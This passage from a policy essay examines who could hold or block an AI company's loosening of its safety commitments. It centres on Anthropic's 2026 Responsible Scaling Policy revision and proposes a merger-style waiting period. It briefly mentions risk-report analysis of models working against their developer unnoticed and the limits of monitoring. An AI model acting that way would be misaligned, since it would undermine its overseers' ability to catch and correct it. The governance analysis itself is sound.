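| Outside party or employee | Stop the change | Publicize it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside the company | No known power | Depends on their contract | Yes, and their departure could be a warning |
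| External auditor | No, unless the company agrees to wait | Depends on who gets the audit | Yes |
| Private certifier | Only by making it expensive | Yes, by withdrawing the certificate | Yes |
| Ordinary shareholders | Rarely, through a lawsuit | Yes | Can sell |
| Large customers | Only by bargaining | Yes, unless their contract forbids it | Yes, when the contract allows |
| Employees | Only by acting together | Within the limits of confidentiality | Yes |

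In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators might hear about a plan to weaken a safety policy weeks before the public does, but there is no sign that they could make a company wait. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies don't, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

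Much therefore depends on what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a reasonable model. The reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic treated them. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

The timing of those reviews is less helpful. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If the board received a report on March 1, 2027, the comments might not arrive until April 7. The board doesn't have to wait for them, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

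About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not assess whether the results were good, so an auditor could confirm that the board followed the proper procedure even if the policy it approved was bad.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump, calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A committee could still be an improvement at Meta or xAI if its members could refuse a weaker policy and the controlling shareholder couldn't remove them for refusing. A committee that only received the auditor's findings would give the company better information but wouldn't restrain it.

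Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a stronger incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would authorize and oversee private organizations that certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would get protection from some lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

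A certifier could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the protection that comes with it, if the developer weakened its safety policy, but it couldn't forbid the change. If the protection stopped on the day the developer adopted the weaker policy and returned only once the certifier had approved the new text, the developer would have a good reason to wait for approval before making the change.

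If developers can choose their certifier, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Ball relies on government oversight to deal with this. The protection would also have to be worth a lot, since a company that expected few lawsuits could give up its certificate and carry on.

### Investors, customers and employees

Anthropic's public shareholders will together have 49.9% of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so they can't outvote the founders. They could try to sue instead. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, $2 million is roughly a millionth of it.

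The case would be much easier to bring than to win. Directors generally meet their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would have made it. A board that read a memo on the risks and then voted for a weaker policy would probably meet that standard. People a dangerous model might hurt can't sue under this rule unless they own enough shares.

Many shareholders may also want the looser policy. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the listing will put new pressure on Anthropic to deliver profits. Even a determined minority of investors can do little, as the example of Meta shows. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

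A large customer could write its own waiting period into a contract. The developer might promise 30 days' notice before any loosening of its safety policy and let the customer leave without a penalty. If enough large customers had this term, a developer would need to consider lost revenue before it changed the policy. But a customer such as a bank mostly cares about risks to itself. It has little reason to give up a useful model because a weaker rule on biological weapons makes everyone else slightly less safe. Some customers would also welcome a model with fewer restrictions.

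Employees often know the most. According to Anthropic (2026), its staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and since February 2026 they can also ask informally about possible violations. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. As with California's whistleblower law, though, a planned loosening of the policy isn't a breach, so the reporting system may not cover it.

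Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of each Risk Report. In July 2026 it loosened this commitment, and it now promises unredacted copies to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones to the rest. Its reason is sensible: some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. But the change means that fewer people can notice when the published report leaves out something important.

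Employees who object can resign, as Jan Leike did. He left OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the criticism. But one resignation couldn't make OpenAI change course.

### Whether insiders would refuse

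Insiders can act faster than a regulator. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had begun presenting its shares to investors only 20 days earlier, which made it an awkward time to hold back products. Twenty days after a merger filing, an agency would still be deciding whether to issue a second request.

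But the pause came from the chief executive, who can presumably also end it. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's management will sometimes give something up for safety, but it doesn't show whether the board or the trust would stop management from doing something it wanted to do.

OpenAI's board tried to overrule management in November 2023 by firing Altman, which it had the legal power to do. Microsoft, other investors and much of the staff, who held valuable shares in the company, pressed for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The comparison is loose because the dispute wasn't over a safety policy, but the directors couldn't uphold their decision once the people the company depended on opposed it.

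Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening. Hadfield seems closer to the truth. The trust could replace a majority of the directors, but if the new board then fought the founders, employees and business partners could threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI.

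A lack of public refusals doesn't prove that these bodies are weak. Directors may persuade management to drop a bad idea before it reaches a vote, much as the threat of a lawsuit keeps some mergers from being proposed. Wollmann could look for deterred mergers by comparing deals before and after the reporting threshold changed, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same for rejected policy drafts. The companies could help by publishing how many proposals to loosen their policies their boards, trustees and committees had sent back, even if they kept the drafts secret.

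Anthropic could also change "in consultation with" to "with the consent of" in its rule on policy changes, and give the trustees 30 days to decide. The trustees would then have notice of any change and could veto it without having to replace any directors. The new rule would also need to require their consent to its own repeal, and it would be safer in the company's charter than in a policy that the board can rewrite.

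## Applying a waiting period to Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and it took effect the same day. The new version dropped the company's promise to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards weren't good enough. No regulator had to approve the change, and the public had no chance to comment first. Because the dates and the main changes are public, we can estimate what a 30-day waiting period would have done.

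### The old promise and the new one

Under the original policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic would "pause the development and deployment process" if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

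Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then has to match their precautions and delay its work until it can.

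Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the usual situation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the leading American companies were often only a few months apart.

The revision also added duties, including the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. These could be more valuable than the old pledge, but dropping the pledge still loosened the policy.

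### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. It says that if a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

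In a post explaining the change, Anthropic adds that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

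The company also blames an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of implementing the highest safeguards. It cites a RAND report that calls the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He is right, but this also means the old promise constrained Anthropic only as much as the procedure for changing it did.

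*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which includes the loss of the pledge. Calvin also objects to the separate "frontier compliance framework". He says it is weaker than the main policy and contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Amodei replied at length and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

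Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, took the revision as a sign that safety methods weren't keeping up with the models. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode".

The critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic, which says the old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also concedes that the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It gave up a promise that had done some good before that promise became hard to keep. Changing the policy early may have been more honest than breaking it later, but it also means nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise.

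### What happened, and when

The first row of this table is invented. The others are real.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 25 | Notice would have been due under a 30-day rule |
| February 10 | Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 hasn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out is getting harder |
| February 19 | Anthropic sets a goal that later appears in its Roadmap |
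| February 24 | Version 3.0 appears and takes effect |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 clarifies two passages after comments from readers |
| July 8 | Version 3.4 revises the threshold for automated AI research |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met that threshold |
| November 30 | Amodei announces that training of the next frontier model will start in January instead of November |

A few outsiders had advance notice, since Painter had reviewed an early draft. But he could only give his opinion, and the public learned of the change when it was already in force.

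### Suppose notice had been due on January 25

Suppose a rule had required Anthropic to publish its revised policy by January 25 and keep following the old one until February 24. The rule would not have given anyone new powers.

California's attorney general could have read the draft and issued subpoenas. But SB 53 mainly punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy may not count as Anthropic's framework under that law, so he might have had no case even if Anthropic had ignored the policy. He would also have had difficulty claiming that the company was deceiving customers, because it was announcing the change openly.

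The EU's AI Office could have asked questions, but its enforcement powers didn't begin until August. Since 2024 Anthropic had voluntarily let the federal government test its new models, but those tests didn't cover changes to its safety policy. Enterprise AI World described the revision in its headline as coming "Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense", and such threats would have made the federal government an awkward reviewer that month.

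Anthropic's board already knew about the revision because it had to approve it. The trust had a right to be consulted but couldn't yet demand an outside review of a Risk Report. A month of public debate might have given the board and the trust better arguments, but it wouldn't have increased their voting power.

That leaves employees, customers and other readers, and there is some evidence that Anthropic responds to readers. After version 3.0 came out, readers told Anthropic that two passages were unclear, and Anthropic rewrote both 37 days later. One change clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. The other confirmed that the company was free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

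With 30 days' notice, Anthropic could probably have fixed both passages before the policy took effect, which would have had some value. But nothing suggests that readers would have persuaded it to restore the pledge. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover, which is very close to how the invented company in the earlier example changed its own promise.

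The wait wouldn't have put much pressure on Anthropic either. There is no sign that the old policy was holding up a training run or a release in February, so the company would have lost almost nothing by waiting a month.

A reviewer with real powers would have had something useful to investigate, though. On February 10, during the hypothetical waiting period, Anthropic said that its assessments of the AI research threshold were more subjective than it would like. The old policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing, for any model that crossed this threshold, how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A reviewer would have wanted to know how close the next model was to the threshold and what the new policy would let Anthropic do with it.

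### The same revision in December

Suppose Anthropic had kept its old pledge all year and given notice on December 1 that it would drop the pledge on December 31. The question of who could stop the change would then matter much more, because the next frontier model is due to start training in January.

A waiting period would also give outsiders more information. Anthropic's plan to sell shares had already forced it to disclose some. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research and then, in an amended filing on November 10, that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based that determination on what it expects from future models. The day before the amended filing, it had said that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

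This distinction could weaken one of the safeguards that version 3.0 added. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold only because of expected progress, it could argue that no existing model triggers the review, though the trust can now ask for a review anyway.

| Who could act | With notice in February | With notice in December |
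|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Could issue subpoenas but had no clear ground to object | Much the same |
| EU AI Office | Could ask questions | Can demand documents and restrict a model in Europe, but can't reject the new wording |
| Federal government | Voluntary testing of models | Voluntary testing, plus a voluntary review before release, mainly for cyber risk |
| Anthropic's board | Could refuse | Can refuse |
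| Anthropic's trust | Could advise | Can advise, and can order an outside review of a Risk Report |
| Evaluators inside the company | None under the September pledge | Have started work, but have no known power to hold a change |
| Investors | No public offering | Get safety disclosures in the share filings |
| Readers, staff and customers | Could criticize | Can criticize, with more to go on |

Almost everyone on the list could learn more in December than in February, but only the AI Office had gained much power to stop anything, and that power applies to models on the European market. In both months, the board was the only body on the list that could clearly refuse the revision itself, and it approved the revision in February.

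### What a real review would need

A waiting-period rule needs someone to receive the filings, and it has to cover every document that contains the company's promises. If it covered only the compliance framework, Anthropic could have made the February change without filing anything.

The filing should also list each promise with its old and new wording. Anthropic's web page has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, whose changes were mostly small, but not for version 3.0, the biggest revision. The change log describes version 3.0 in two sentences, one of which is a link to the explanatory post.

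The reviewer then needs a right to see the company's internal analysis, and the wait shouldn't end until the company has handed it over. Much of this material already exists. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how a model might work against the company without anyone noticing, the limits of its monitoring, and changes to the policy since the last report. A reviewer would need the unredacted version, along with whatever management told the board about its reasons for wanting the new text.

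It is harder to write a standard for when the reviewer should object. The February revision is an example, because the dispute was mainly over whose risk counts. Dropping the pledge would probably fail a test of whether the change lets a company take bigger risks with its own models. Anthropic has a serious argument under a test of whether the change makes the world as a whole less safe, but so does every other developer with a careless rival, and the reviewer would have to predict what all of them would do.

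A workable standard might let a reviewer object if a change would probably allow a training run, internal use or release that the old text would have stopped, unless the company shows that the risk is no greater. The company could still argue that pausing while its competitors continued would be worse, but it would need evidence about particular competitors, and any permission granted on that basis would end when the evidence no longer held.

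The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. A small correction could reasonably take effect if the reviewer hasn't objected after 30 days. If the company wants to delete a promise to pause or to keep a safeguard, the old text should stay in force until the reviewer decides. To prevent endless delay, the company should be able to ask a judge for a decision after a fixed time, perhaps 120 days.

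Finally, a court or a group of trustees must be able to pause the change, and the pause must cover whatever the new wording would permit. In the December example, Anthropic couldn't start January's training run under the new rules until the review ended.

If this system had existed in January 2026, the reviewer would almost certainly have asked for more information, because the revision removed the policy's central promise. The reviewer could then have accepted Anthropic's argument about competitors and asked for one change to the new text instead of vetoing the revision.

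Version 3.0's promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The reviewer could have asked Anthropic to reword the promise so that it would delay unless there was clear evidence that a competitor *was* close. The change would matter only when the evidence is unclear, because the new wording would then require a delay and the original doesn't. Asking for it would be similar to letting a merger go ahead on the condition that the buyer sells some gas stations.

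Merger investigations averaged about nine months in early 2026. A review of that length starting on January 25 would have finished in time, in late October, about two weeks before Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold. The same review starting in December would finish long after the January training run had begun, unless somebody could stop the run from starting.

### Three ways to create it

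Legislators could pass a statute, a company could make a binding promise to an attorney general, or Anthropic could amend its charter to give its trustees a veto. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| | Statute | Promise to an attorney general | Charter clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Every large developer | A company that agrees to it | A company that adopts it |
| Who can hold a change | An agency, through a court | The attorney general, through a court | The trustees |
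| Why a company would accept it | It has no choice | To settle a case or win approval for something else | Its founders and board want it |
| How it could end | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides a state one | Expiry or renegotiation | A charter amendment, unless the trustees must consent |
| Time to create | A year or more | Months, once there is a case | Months |

Anthropic has argued for something like the first route. In version 3.0, it says the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Mathur reports that Amodei went further in his November essay and proposed letting regulators block releases, training and internal use.

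He also wants a waiting period. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend this wait, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exception for safety work. The wait would apply to the use of the model regardless of the company's policy, so a developer couldn't avoid it by rewriting that policy. If Congress created an agency with these powers, letting it review loosened policies too would be a fairly small step.

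But the details could easily go wrong. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in the fall, and Calvin complained that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. In Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newer proposal comes across as a minimum, and Amodei as opposed to broadly overriding the states.

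The precedent for the second route is OpenAI's promise to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice, made when it wanted to restructure. Anthropic isn't asking for anything similar, so California would need either Anthropic's goodwill or a strong lawsuit against it. OpenAI is a more likely candidate, since California could ask for notice of policy changes as part of a settlement over the Hugging Face attack.

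A charter clause giving the trustees a veto would be the most direct response to the February policy revision. With their majority of the general votes after the listing, the founders could probably get the clause adopted if the board agreed. They could probably also repeal it later, unless repeal required the trustees' consent. Even with a veto, the trustees might not use it.

The charter clause looks like the quickest option for Anthropic alone, but only a statute would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. The company said it couldn't promise to pause while its competitors were free to continue, and Anthropic's trustees have no power over Google or xAI.

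### Objections

AI law mostly lacks a legal test like the one judges have applied to mergers for decades. But a reviewer of safety policies could start from the company's old promise, which describes a level of caution the company once thought right, and would only have to compare the new text with it.

That doesn't remove the uncertainty about the models. If Anthropic's tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. It seems fairer to put that burden on the company, which made the promise, wants to drop it and has most of the evidence. Developers would then lose some cases in which the change was harmless.

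A second worry is that companies would promise less from the start if they would later need permission to withdraw a promise. This is a serious problem, and to some extent companies have promised less even without any review. Anthropic, for example, describes the goals in its Roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Such goals can still be useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by its own assessment, the company met one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. A law could reduce the problem by letting companies make promises that expire on a set date without a review. A company could then try a strict rule for a year without having to keep it afterward. For the most important safeguards, only a legal minimum would stop a company from promising nothing.

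The reviewer might also be short of staff, though the small number of developers would help. If five companies each filed five revisions a year and paid $1 million per filing, the fees would raise $25 million, enough for about 90 people at the cost per person in the FTC's budget request for merger enforcement. Charging for every filing would also give companies a reason to combine minor edits.

Money wouldn't protect the reviewer from capture. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also thinks that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. By contrast, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police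 itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it.

Both concerns are reasonable, and a hostile government could be as much of a problem as a friendly one. An administration in a dispute with a developer might delay a sensible revision to win a concession on something else. The best protection is to keep the reviewer's power narrow. It should be able to keep the old text in force but not write a new one, and it should have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. It would also help if a state could object when the federal reviewer didn't, as twelve states did over the Paramount merger.

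A developer could avoid the waiting period by keeping the policy's text and changing its conduct, without openly breaking a rule. If the policy says the company will pause when a model crosses a threshold, and the tests are ambiguous, the company can decide that the model hasn't crossed it.

Anthropic already promises to report noteworthy changes from the safety practices described in its Risk Reports, but generally in the next report, which may be months away. A waiting rule should cover those practices too, and evaluators inside the company could check whether staff are still following them. The reviewer should also see each decision that a model falls below a threshold. Even then, a company determined to deceive everyone might succeed for a while, as KKR allegedly did with its merger filings.

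The last objection is that loosening a policy sometimes fixes a bad rule. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between its full evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality, and that one evaluation had improved because staff took three extra days to finish it. A reviewer could probably have approved this change within the first 30 days.

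Another small edit would have deserved a closer look. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on a few employees stealing a model. That may well be correct, but Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that same month, so it lowered the standard at about the time it first had to meet it. A reviewer who asked what the company planned to do in the next few weeks would notice this timing, which is easy to miss when comparing the two texts.
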